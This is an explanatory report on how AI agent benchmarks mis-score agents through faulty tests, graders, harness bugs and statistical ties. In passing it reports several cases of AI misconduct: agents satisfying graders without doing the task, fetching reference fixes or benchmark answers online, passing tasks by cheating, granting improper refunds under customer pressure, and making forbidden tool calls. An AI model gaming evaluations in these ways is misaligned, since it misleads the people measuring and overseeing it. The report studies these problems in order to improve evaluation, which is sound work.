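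The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches by the 30 leading agents. They caught at least one wrong patch on 251 of the 500 Verified tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the average score fell by 14.6 points. Of 100 rejected patches reviewed manually, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed other cases.

One task asks for a change to how Django passes a password to a database program. The password has to be text, so the reference solution converts it. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. These patches fail the new test, which uses a password of another type.

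Adding tests like this can create new false rejections. A programmer might reasonably expect the conversion, but a new test that checks for something the issue does not imply has the same fault as the wide tests in OpenAI's audit. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests too closely tied to the reference solution. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. If they instead add no new tests to those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%, and the average drop is 11.2 points. The estimate of false acceptances is still substantial under this more cautious method, but it depends on the researchers' judgement of which solutions are valid.

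The 19.8% is the share of recorded successes that were wrong, which differs from the false acceptance rate *a*. For the top agent, the original tests passed 394 patches, and the new tests rejected 83 (21%) of them. Another 106 patches failed the original tests. If all of those failures were genuine, the agent produced 189 wrong patches and the original tests accepted 83 of them, so *a* was 44%. A strong agent's wrong patches are often nearly right, which makes them hard to catch with a limited set of tests.

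False acceptance rates also differ between agents. Dong, Zhan and Hu rechecked the 30 leading agents with the strengthened tests and rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's previously passing patches. The differences were larger than chance would explain, so false acceptances can affect rankings as well as individual scores.

A harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests. Strengthening the tests with the same method lowered scores on a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-Bench Verified.

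In SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's audit found tests that reject good patches, while SWE-ABS found tests that accept bad ones. These errors could partly cancel out in an agent's score. In an extreme case, the top agent might have written correct patches for all 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty, only for the tests to reject every one. Counting those patches as successes would add 16.4 points to the agent's score, almost exactly what SWE-ABS subtracted. The original score would then be about right, although a third of the pass/fail results behind it were wrong. Nobody has combined the two audits task by task, so it is unknown how far the errors actually cancel out.

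Agents also sometimes satisfy a grader without doing the task at all, as Shao and colleagues found across several benchmarks.

### Wrong failures in computer use

Graders for office and web tasks make similar mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) examined 150 trials that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently read each transcript, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the trials, including all those the models disagreed on.

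The audit found that 15.3% of the failures were not the agent's fault (95% confidence interval: 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the failures, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected its work, and in another 4.7%, the task was broken. The reviewers could not decide about a further 3.3%.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | False rejections | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
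| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

On WebArena, one agent correctly listed the five posts in a forum's top ten that recommended a single book, but the grader marked its answer wrong. On OSWorld, one task was about the computer's battery, but the virtual computer had no battery information. On AssistantBench, where agents answer questions using the live web, some tasks failed because search engines stopped working or required proof that the user was human.

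The results for individual benchmarks are uncertain because the samples are small. The study found no grading errors in 24 recorded failures from WorkArena, which tests agents in business software, but a true error rate of 10% would produce that result about 8% of the time. The study also sampled only recorded failures, so it doesn't estimate how often graders marked failed attempts as successes.

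The 10.7% figure is a share of recorded failures, so the value of *r* it implies depends on the agent's score. If the grader never accepts a wrong solution, an agent with a recorded score of 50% had correct solutions rejected in 5.4% of its trials, which is about 10% of all its correct solutions. For an agent with a recorded score of 20%, the figures are 8.6% and about 30%. The rejection rate can therefore be high even when the share of mistaken failures is low, if the agent usually fails.

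### Typical errors of different graders

Each kind of grader tends to make different mistakes, so a benchmark developer has to consider which ones would do more harm.

| Grader | Correct work it may reject | Wrong work it may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Code with an unexpected name, message or structure | Code that fails in cases the tests do not try |
| Final-state checks | A valid result that the developer did not foresee | Inaction when nothing should change, or damage outside the checked state |
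| String matching | A right answer in different words | A wrong answer that contains the expected words |
| Model judges with rubrics | Work whose evidence the judge cannot see or interpret | A convincing but false report of success |
| Human experts | Sound work that does not follow their preferences | Faults that they overlook or do not test for |

OpenAI notes that unit tests taken from pull requests check one particular change. Tests work better when they are written for the benchmark and accept any solution that meets the task description. Developers need to try such tests on several correct solutions as well as wrong ones, because running only the reference solution cannot show whether the tests reject other correct solutions.

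*Final-state checks* let an agent complete a task in its own way, but the developer has to list every acceptable result. In OSWorld, the grader may have to examine files, settings and the state of several programs. According to Dong, Zhan and Hu, OSWorld's developers reported spending twice as much effort per task on the grader as on the task itself. Final-state checks can also pass an agent that does nothing, as tau-bench does on some tasks where the agent should refuse the request.

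*String matching* is simplest when an answer has one standard form, such as a number or an identification code. It works poorly for answers with many possible phrasings, and it caused the five false rejections on WebArena. Accepting more wordings reduces these errors but makes wrong answers more likely to match.

*Model judges* can recognize answers that the developer did not anticipate. They usually follow a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for scoring each one, but they need enough evidence to apply it. In the computer-use study, GPT-5.5 detected 14 false rejections with screenshots in the transcripts and 8 without them, while Claude Sonnet detected 10 and 6. With the screenshots, the two models gave the same verdict on 92.7% of all trials, but they could both be wrong when they agree.

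*Human experts* can judge qualities that are hard to specify, such as whether a patch is easy to maintain, but they also disagree. In the computer-use audit, one group found that 13.5% of the 104 reviewed failures had been graded wrongly, while the other found 20.2%. These trials included all the models' disagreements, so they were harder than average. Even so, an evaluator using only one group could have reported a noticeably different error rate depending on which group they chose.

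Reviewers often start with recorded failures, because a capable agent has fewer of them. Restoring all the false rejections for the strong agent in this section's first table would raise its score from 77.5% to 91%, close to its true rate of 90%. But the same review would raise the weakest agent's score from 25% to 28%, further from its true rate of 20%. To correct both scores, reviewers also need to check a sample of recorded successes.

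## The evaluation software as part of the measurement

A grader can assess only what the scaffold and the harness pass to it, and either can change a score even if the model, tasks and grading rule stay the same.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 places agents in unfamiliar interactive environments without telling them the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on this benchmark, but only with a special setup that includes a "provider adapter". On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

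ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both setups, which it calls "harnesses" although they function as scaffolds. With the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard setup and 99.9% for $19,000 with the adapter.

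Changing the setup therefore moved the score by 37 points for the older model and 30 for the newer one. The difference between the models was only 8 points on the standard setup and 0.1 points with the adapter. A reader who compared the older model's 99.9% with the newer model's 70.3% would wrongly conclude that the older model was better.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher score to the software, but the lower score also depends on software. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, which makes it better for comparing models but can lower the score of a model that works best with its full reasoning history. The adapter's score is more useful to a developer whose system will also keep that history.

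### Scaffold effects and chance

HAL's team saw how much a scaffold can matter on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini got far better results from Claude Opus 4.5 by replacing the team's scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Anthropic's Claude Code. The new agent scored 77.8%, or 95.5% after people corrected some grading errors, and the team declared the benchmark solved. The same change did not help the older Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 51.1% with CORE-Agent but is listed at 42.2% with Claude Code on HAL's *Claude Code* page. That drop amounts to four of the benchmark's 45 tasks and may be chance.

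To separate scaffold effects from chance, researchers need to know how much results vary between identical runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent) and repeated some of the runs unchanged. They also blocked internet access, because the models had fetched the original fix from GitHub in 71% of the early DeepSeek and Qwen trials.

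On the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that take people longest, switching scaffolds changed the result of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same agent. No scaffold was best for every model. On a set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of 12 comparisons between two scaffolds running the same model.

Some pairings of model and scaffold did show large effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds on the larger set. The model's responses often hit the output limit, and OpenCode does not prompt it to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both of its runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. The cost gap between the cheapest and most expensive scaffold also varied by model, from under 10% to a factor of three or four.

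Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, found bigger effects. They combined four models with four scaffolds and ran every task four times. On 45 SWE-bench tasks, MiniMax M3 scored 62.8% with OpenCode but 30.6% with OpenAI's Codex CLI. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview scored 32.2% with OpenCode and 36.1% with Codex CLI, so the better model depended on the scaffold. The two studies used mostly different models and scaffolds, which may explain the difference in effect size. For the combination they share, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode, the scores were similar, at about 24% and 22%.

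A poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can also make the scaffold look worse than it is. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring *valid completion* separately from success. A trial is valid if it ends normally and leaves something the grader can assess, whether or not the work is correct. On ClawMark, a test of office work that spans several simulated days, every trial of Kimi K2.7 with Codex CLI was valid, but the average score was only 12 out of 100. With a scaffold called DeepAgents, only 53% of trials were valid, but the average score was 59. A harness that gave zero to every trial that ended abnormally would cut the DeepAgents score by nearly a third.

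### Trials that never reached the grader

Yangze Liu, who co-wrote the scaffold comparison, later checked the harnesses behind two public leaderboards, HAL and the one for τ²-bench (the successor to tau-bench). *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* describes four errors that Liu found by recalculating results from published files, without running any agent.

One of them affected HAL's comparison of two scaffolds on tau-bench's airline tasks. Tool-Calling was written for tau-bench, while HAL's own Generalist works on several benchmarks. Across nine models, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. It seemed to score lower because it wasn't specialized for tau-bench.

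Most of that gap came from the way the Generalist ends a conversation. Tau-bench runs its grader only when the conversation formally ends, which happens if the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. A solved task could therefore become a recorded failure as follows:

1. The Generalist does what the customer asked, for example by changing a reservation.
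2. It sends the customer a closing message and shuts down.
3. The simulated customer, who did not expect this message, usually replies without the stop signal.
4. The agent takes no further step, so tau-bench never registers the end of the conversation and never checks the database.
5. HAL stores the trial with a reward of zero, exactly as it would store a failure.

The grader ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's trials but only 51% of the Generalist's. Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied tau-bench's grading rule to the ungraded trials. The Generalist's accuracy on the 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%, closing the accuracy gap with Tool-Calling.

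Much of this gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged, which is a weakness of tau-bench itself. The correction makes the comparison fair, because Tool-Calling had already benefited from the same lenient rule, but it does not show that the Generalist solved all the extra tasks it passed. The evidence is stronger for tasks that require a change to the database, where the Generalist's accuracy rose from 28% to 33% and all 23 newly passing trials contained the required change.

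The results also varied by model despite the pooled tie. With every trial graded, the Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points, but it led by at least 10 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. HAL's broader finding that general scaffolds are less accurate now rests on its other two comparisons, in which the specialized scaffold won 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on the small version of SWE-bench Verified.

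### Doubled costs, misattributed actions and changing graders

Many of HAL's reported costs were wrong because one model call can pass through two layers of software. The harness logged the outer and inner calls separately, with the same response and token count, and added them together. This exactly doubled the cost in 70 of 134 runs, while 46 runs had the right cost. For example, HAL listed one run with Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, when the true cost was $74.99.

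If HAL had doubled every cost, the agents would have kept their relative positions, but doubling only some costs can change which agents are on the Pareto frontier. HAL's largest cost differences would remain after correction. Of the two agents that tied on SciCode, the more expensive one would still cost 32 times as much as the other if its figure were halved. According to HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page, the costs also leave out discounts for cached input, so even a corrected figure may exceed what the team paid.

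Another error put the grader's actions into the agents' records. tau-bench's grader carries out the reference solution in the same environment the agent used to determine what the database should look like. That environment adds every action to one list, and HAL saved the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of those records, the agent had called no tools but appeared to have carried out the complete reference solution.

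Training a model on these records would mean training it partly on the answer key. Cutting the extra actions off the end of each record does not always work, because in some Generalist trials they are in the middle. Liu's first audit missed 73 trials for this reason, and Liu later published a correction.

The remaining error arose when τ²-bench's maintainers improved their graders and offered a command for re-grading old transcripts. Liu describes three cases:

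- **Banking:** The maintainers announced that new scores would not be comparable with old ones. Re-grading reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise rankings and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- **Airline:** A new release changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks. Its notes listed the changes but did not warn about comparability. On four older files, the new criteria changed 77 of 800 results and moved models' scores by anything from −7 to +2.5 points.
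- **Telecom:** The command failed to recognize that four files came from agents working without a simulated customer. It rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, so replayed calls to those tools failed. The command gave warnings but carried on, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. One fell from 99% to 17%.

Only the telecom case was an outright bug. The banking and airline changes corrected real faults in the grading, but a leaderboard that mixes scores from before and after those changes compares results from two different tests.

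### What HAL corrected

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. Within five weeks the HAL team had reproduced all three and posted warnings on its website that some costs count calls twice, that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound, and that users should remove the reference actions before analyzing an agent's behavior.

HAL archived its code in July and had not recalculated the costs or the airline scores as of 3 November. Anyone who downloaded the transcripts before October has a copy without the warnings. The maintainers of tau-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports by 3 November, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom bug was still waiting for approval.

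Liu examined only two leaderboards, so the audit cannot show how common such errors are. There is reason to expect more, because other evaluations share features such as layered logging and graders that wait for a conversation to end. When Liu re-graded Generalist trials that HAL had already graded, the results matched in only 84% of them. Nearly all the mismatches were trials that passed under HAL but failed on replay, so the method probably understates the Generalist's performance.

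None of the errors changes which generation of models is stronger. They matter more to someone choosing between two scaffolds or two similarly priced agents, and a leaderboard that lists scaffolds and costs separately encourages readers to make these comparisons.

### What transcripts reveal

Liu could check HAL because its team publishes full transcripts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should examine transcripts routinely. It defines *log analysis* as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, actions and outputs, including the grader's decision. Transcripts help evaluators check whether a score is valid and show whether the agent did anything dangerous during the run.

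HAL's log analysis shows that a pass rate can hide how agents succeed or fail. Kapoor and colleagues had language models search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for specific behaviors, and they checked a sample of the results by hand. On AssistantBench, they found eight cases in which an agent had come across the benchmark's answers online. In roughly 40% of failed tasks across the three benchmarks, the agent had run into at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. In airline transcripts, reviewed separately, some agents had paid for flights with the wrong credit card, which a grader records as an ordinary failure.

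Some failures came from contradictory instructions. AssistantBench tells agents to leave the answer blank if they cannot find it, but the scaffold told them to give an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents therefore lost points for writing an explanation instead of leaving the answer blank.

Log analysis also led HAL to withdraw a scaffold. Tau-bench's official code included a "few-shot" scaffold, which shows the model worked examples before it starts. Some of these examples were tasks from the test. The team discovered this in the transcripts only after paying for the runs, and removed the results from the leaderboard in December 2025.

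Kirgis and colleagues applied the method to 13 models on tau-bench's airline tasks. They first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially ones where stronger agents did relatively worse. Then they had language models judge the transcripts and checked each task themselves. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The two averages imply that agents had a pass^5 of only 1.6% on the 25 excluded tasks. Removing tasks that agents nearly always fail raises the average whether those tasks are faulty or just hard, so the increase alone doesn't show that they were faulty. The manual checks suggest that they were, as does an earlier study by Cuadron and colleagues that independently found many of the same problems.

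The transcripts also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade, which would matter to an airline whose customers often argue.

### Whether log analysis is worth the trouble

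Kirgis and colleagues think better benchmarks would help, but that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find in a long task. If only results matter, as may be true in a customer's actual job, an unexpected shortcut is a sign of ability. But in a test, the shortcut may work only because of a flaw in the environment, and then success does not predict how the agent will do elsewhere.

The language models reading the transcripts make mistakes too, and reading millions of tokens is expensive, so an evaluator with a fixed budget might learn more from extra trials. Kirgis and colleagues answer that spotting a specific behavior in a transcript is easier than completing the task, and that an evaluator learns more from reading a few transcripts closely than from further runs. They do not test this trade-off. The better choice probably depends on the question, since more trials would give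 a better estimate of an agent's consistency but would never have exposed the leaked examples in the few-shot scaffold.

They recommend comparing the language model's labels with human judgements on transcripts not used to write its instructions. The accuracy needed depends on the purpose. An evaluator looking for deleted databases can accept false alarms, because a person can quickly check each one, but should avoid missing real cases. An evaluator estimating how often agents cheat has to control both kinds of error. Evaluators should also be careful when inferring causes. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their own work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, but this may be because work is easier to check on easier tasks.

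Even a careful reader of the logs can be misled if the logs are wrong. A reviewer who saw the reference solution listed among an agent's actions would conclude that the agent had done the work. Logs therefore need to record whether the agent, the simulated customer or the grader took each action. HAL's team found the leaked examples by analyzing logs from the airline benchmark, but the other errors remained until Liu recalculated the results.

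### Checks on the harness

Liu proposes several inexpensive checks, most of which use information the harness already has.

| Check | What to publish | What it would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Graded fraction | The share of trials that reached the grader | Ungraded trials stored as failures |
| Deduplicated cost | The cost with each model call counted once, and its ratio to the raw total | Doubled costs |
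| Labelled actions | Who took each action: agent, simulated customer or grader | The grader's actions in agents' records |
| Pinned versions | The version of the grader and tasks behind each score | Comparisons between scores from different graders |
| Re-grading differences | Every result that changed, with the command stopping if too many replayed calls fail | Changed rankings and the collapse in telecom scores |

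The graded fraction is especially informative. If HAL had reported the Generalist's accuracy as 30% with 51% of trials graded, readers could have worked out that the true accuracy was between 30% and 79%, depending on the results of the ungraded trials.

Pinning a version keeps scores comparable, but it also preserves any faults in that version, so maintainers still have to fix their graders. For its latest major release, τ²-bench uses a reasonable compromise, keeping the old and new results on separate pages with a warning not to compare them. For archives that can no longer change, Liu suggests adding a file that lists the known errors and affected records, so that the warning stays with the data.

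In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) propose a broader standard for publishing results. They examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and found that none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped trials next to the score. Most dropped such trials without showing how many, while others treated them as ordinary failures. For example, if an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 trials and 20 others crash, it scores 60% if the crashes count as failures and 75% if the harness drops them.

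The researchers also re-graded saved results from several benchmarks, changing only the scoring rule. The largest change was on MLE-bench, where the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of a pass and 13.3% under another, a difference of 20.9 points. On tau-bench, whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked higher depended on the grader.

A *rollout card* is a package of files that lets others repeat such calculations. It contains the full record of each trial, including crashes and the files the agent produced, and the exact rule behind every reported score. It also includes a "drops manifest", which lists the trials and information those rules left out. Researchers can then ask questions the original study did not consider. In one set of published records, Masters and colleagues found that 20.6% of the responses certified as safe included forbidden tool calls.

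Full records can expose private data, trade secrets or the answers to test tasks. A card can leave out sensitive parts as long as it lists what is missing and why. Kirgis and colleagues suggest giving independent evaluators controlled access to the omitted parts. HAL encrypts its transcripts to keep them out of training data but publishes the means to decrypt them, which allowed Liu to find the errors.

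## Saturation, statistical ties and partial credit

An agent can lead a leaderboard by luck even when the harness, grader and tasks are sound, because its score comes from a limited number of tasks. A benchmark is *saturated* when the differences between the best agents' scores could as easily come from luck as from ability, so it no longer separates them.

### The standard error of a pass rate

The *standard error* estimates how far a score would typically move if the evaluator ran the agent again on different tasks of the same kind. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, with one trial each, then

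standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a score of 78% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 500), or about 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 3.6 points, so it runs from 74.4% to 81.6%. Halving its width takes four times as many tasks.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. DROP, a reading test, violates this assumption because it has several questions about each passage. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the correct standard error on DROP was three times the one the formula gives. Many SWE-bench tasks come from the same project, so their results may also be related.

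The interval is also unreliable for small benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations with 100 tasks in which intervals labelled 95% contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For an agent that passes 20 out of 20 tasks, the standard error is zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, would put that agent's true rate between 84% and 100%.

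### Comparing agents on the same tasks

If two agents each score 79% on separate sets of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.6 points. Leaderboards give all agents the same tasks, so an evaluator can compare results task by task. Tasks that both agents solve or both fail add nothing to the difference, and an unusually easy or hard set of tasks affects both agents alike.

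If one agent alone solves *b* tasks and the other alone solves *c*, then

difference = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error ≈ √(*b* + *c*) / *n*

The approximation works when the difference is small. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports that the two leading agents on SWE-bench Verified each solve 396 of the 500 tasks, with 378 in common. Each agent solves 18 tasks that the other fails, so the paired standard error is √36 / 500, or 1.2 percentage points, less than half the unpaired standard error.

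Most neighbors on the leaderboard overlap less than these two. In the top thirty, the median neighboring pair gets different results on 61 tasks, so one agent would need a lead of about 15 tasks (1.96 × √61) to be significantly better. The median lead is one task. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference within any of the 29 neighboring pairs.

A reader who has only the published scores can't do this calculation, but Wang (2025) offers a rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. At 78% on 500 tasks, a lead of less than 3.6 points is therefore doubtful.

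Repeated trials can reduce the error from an agent's inconsistency, which Wang found is usually larger than the error from the choice of tasks. Wang compared two versions of a model during training on SWE-bench Verified. Averaging each version's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between them from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. SWE-bench publishes only one run per agent, so its readers cannot average results in this way.

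Liu and colleagues estimate that it would take about 26,000 similar tasks to separate a typical pair of adjacent entries near the top of the ranking.

### Tiers on three leaderboards

A leaderboard can group agents into *tiers*, sets of agents that the benchmark cannot tell apart, instead of giving each one a rank. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong and colleagues walk down the ranking and start a new tier whenever an agent is significantly worse than the current tier's leader. A top ten contains 45 pairs, so testing each pair separately at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average if all ten agents were equal. The study therefore tests them together:

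1. For each pair, divide the average difference in task results by its paired standard error.
2. Within each task, shuffle the results among the agents, which creates data in which no agent is better than another.
3. Record the largest value for any pair, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Count a real difference as significant only if it exceeds the largest value in 95% of the shuffles.
5. Set aside the pairs that pass, and repeat the test on the rest.

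The top ten agents form a single tier on each of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. They form two on OSWorld-Verified, where only seven of the ten have per-task results. No neighboring pair is separable on any of the three leaderboards. The SWE-bench Verified top ten spanned 19.2 points and three tiers in September 2024 but now span 3.6 points.

The test can separate agents when the gaps are larger. It has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6.3 points, and it put ten real entries spaced 5.7 points apart into ten separate tiers. The largest gap between neighbors in the current SWE-bench top ten is 1.4 points. Huang (2026) also found in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* that none of the 45 pairs in that top ten could be separated after correcting for the number of comparisons.

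A statistical tie does not show that two agents are equally good, and the boundaries of a tier depend on the method. Dong and colleagues put 23 of the top thirty agents in the leading tier, but when they redrew the 500 tasks at random, the top ten split into two tiers 59% of the time. Liu and colleagues put eight agents in the leading tier, or 19 after correcting for multiple comparisons. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly redrew the tasks, re-ranked the agents, and grouped those whose plausible ranks overlapped. This put 13 agents in the leading tier, and each of the top two could plausibly rank anywhere from first to sixth.

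Xu and colleagues also estimate that luck inflates the top score by 0.9 points. Correcting for this would lower the leaders' 79.2% to 78.3%. The inflation arises because an agent that comes first among many close competitors has probably had better luck than most of them, an effect known as the *winner's curse*. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of the seven may have been real improvements, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

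Despite these ties, SWE-bench is still useful for comparing agents whose abilities differ more. On the original benchmark, which has 2,294 tasks and agents scoring from 0.2% to 52.6%, Liu and colleagues could separate 14 of 23 neighboring pairs. Other leaderboards also have fewer ties. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has too few questions to separate four of the nine neighboring pairs in its top ten.

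### What corrected grading changes

SWE-bench Verified accepts many wrong patches, so better tests might be expected to rank agents more reliably. When Dong and colleagues re-ranked the top thirty agents without the passes that the strengthened tests from SWE-ABS reject, 8 of the 18 neighboring pairs that had not been exactly tied switched order.

This is weak evidence that the original tests had put agents in the wrong order, because deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random also reversed about eight pairs (95% range 4 to 11). The original order was so close to chance that almost any change of this size would have disturbed it. No neighboring pair was separable after the correction either.

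The correction did shrink the leading tier from 23 agents to five, so a buyer choosing from that tier would have a much shorter list. The other 18 remained nearly tied with each other.

Removing tasks that all the leading agents solve or all fail does not help distinguish agents ranked next to each other. The top ten all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51. When Liu and colleagues re-scored the top thirty on only the 209 tasks where results differed among the top twenty, the spread in scores widened from 8.8 to 18.7 points. But they still could not statistically separate any neighbors, because a paired comparison already ignores tasks on which both agents get the same result.

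### Saturation and stagnation

Agents can be statistically tied because they have all mastered the tasks or because they are all stuck. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark *saturated* if its top models are tied near the highest achievable score, and *stagnated* if they are tied below it. Saturation can be good news, since it may mean models can do the task reliably.

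The distinction is hard to apply to SWE-bench Verified. No agent scores above 80%, but the top ten together solve 91% of the tasks, so there seems to be room for improvement. However, some of the remaining tasks are faulty, and nobody knows exactly how many of them a correct solution could pass.

Akhtar and colleagues measured the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on 60 language-model benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 were private.

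The count of 29 depends on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions, so a 500-question benchmark counts as if it had about 22. When they used the actual number, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark can look saturated whether models have mastered it or just stopped improving.

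### What a pass mark hides

Dong and colleagues' other main claim is that pass/fail grading hides differences among agents that all beat the *reference*, which is the human result or expert solution that sets the pass mark. They tested this on ALE-Bench, which does not normally use a pass mark.

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 programming contests whose problems have no known best answer. In one, a program must choose a set of deliveries and plan the shortest route it can. The benchmark converts an agent's rank among the human contestants into a performance score, usually between 0 and 3,500. Agents can keep improving after they beat the best human.

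By this score, the top ten of 145 models form three tiers. When Dong and colleagues instead gave a pass to any run that matched the median human, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten merged into one tier. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, some narrowly and others by a wide margin, but pass/fail scoring gives them all the same credit. Adding partial credit for runs below the median did not separate the top ten either. Graded credit above the median restored the three tiers, although with only 40 problems the evidence is firm for just two tiers.

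The same thing happens on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where one task is to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the new query's running time, compares it with a threshold and discards the measurement. Tests for 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks measure a quantity in this way.

Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 of these with the tests changed only to print the measurement. They gave four models three trials per task, or 156 runs in total, which cost about $115. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied under pass/fail grading. On a task to speed up a financial calculation, all of these models' runs passed, but Opus's median speedup was 10.9-fold, while the other two models had medians of 1.3-fold, about the same as the reference solution. On a task to recover a machine-learning model, their median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60.

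These differences on single tasks are large, but the evidence for a new overall ranking is weak. The measurements separated four of the six pairs of models, while pass/fail scores separated three. When the researchers considered only passing runs, the measurements no longer separated the extra pair, Opus and Gemini. The measurements also made two runs that had passed by cheating, both by a fourth model, GPT-5.3 Codex, stand out in the printed results.

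A pass rate also leaves out token use and cost. Six of the tied top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 recorded their token use, and their median tokens per run varied by a factor of 7.3. For the four that the researchers could price, the median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. The cheapest of these four used the model with the highest price per token.

### The log-ratio score

To reward results better than the reference, Dong and colleagues derive a score from two conditions. Let *J* be the measured quantity, such as running time, and let *J*(base) be its value at a baseline, such as the original slow program.

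The score should not depend on the unit, so that it is the same in seconds and minutes. It must therefore be a function *f* of the ratio *x* = *J* / *J*(base). Credit should also add up when improvements are combined, so halving the running time twice earns twice as much as halving it once:

*f*(*xy*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*)

The only continuous functions that satisfy this equation have the form *f*(*x*) = *k* log *x*. Choosing *k* so that the reference scores 1 gives

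score = log(*J* / *J*(base)) / log(*J*(ref) / *J*(base))

Anything worse than the baseline scores 0, as does any run that fails the benchmark's validity checks, such as a fast program that gives wrong answers. The maximum is 3. With a baseline of 100 seconds and a reference of 50, the scores are:

| Running time (seconds) | Pass/fail | Log-ratio score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 0 | 0.42 |
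| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1 | log(0.25) / log(0.5) = 2 |
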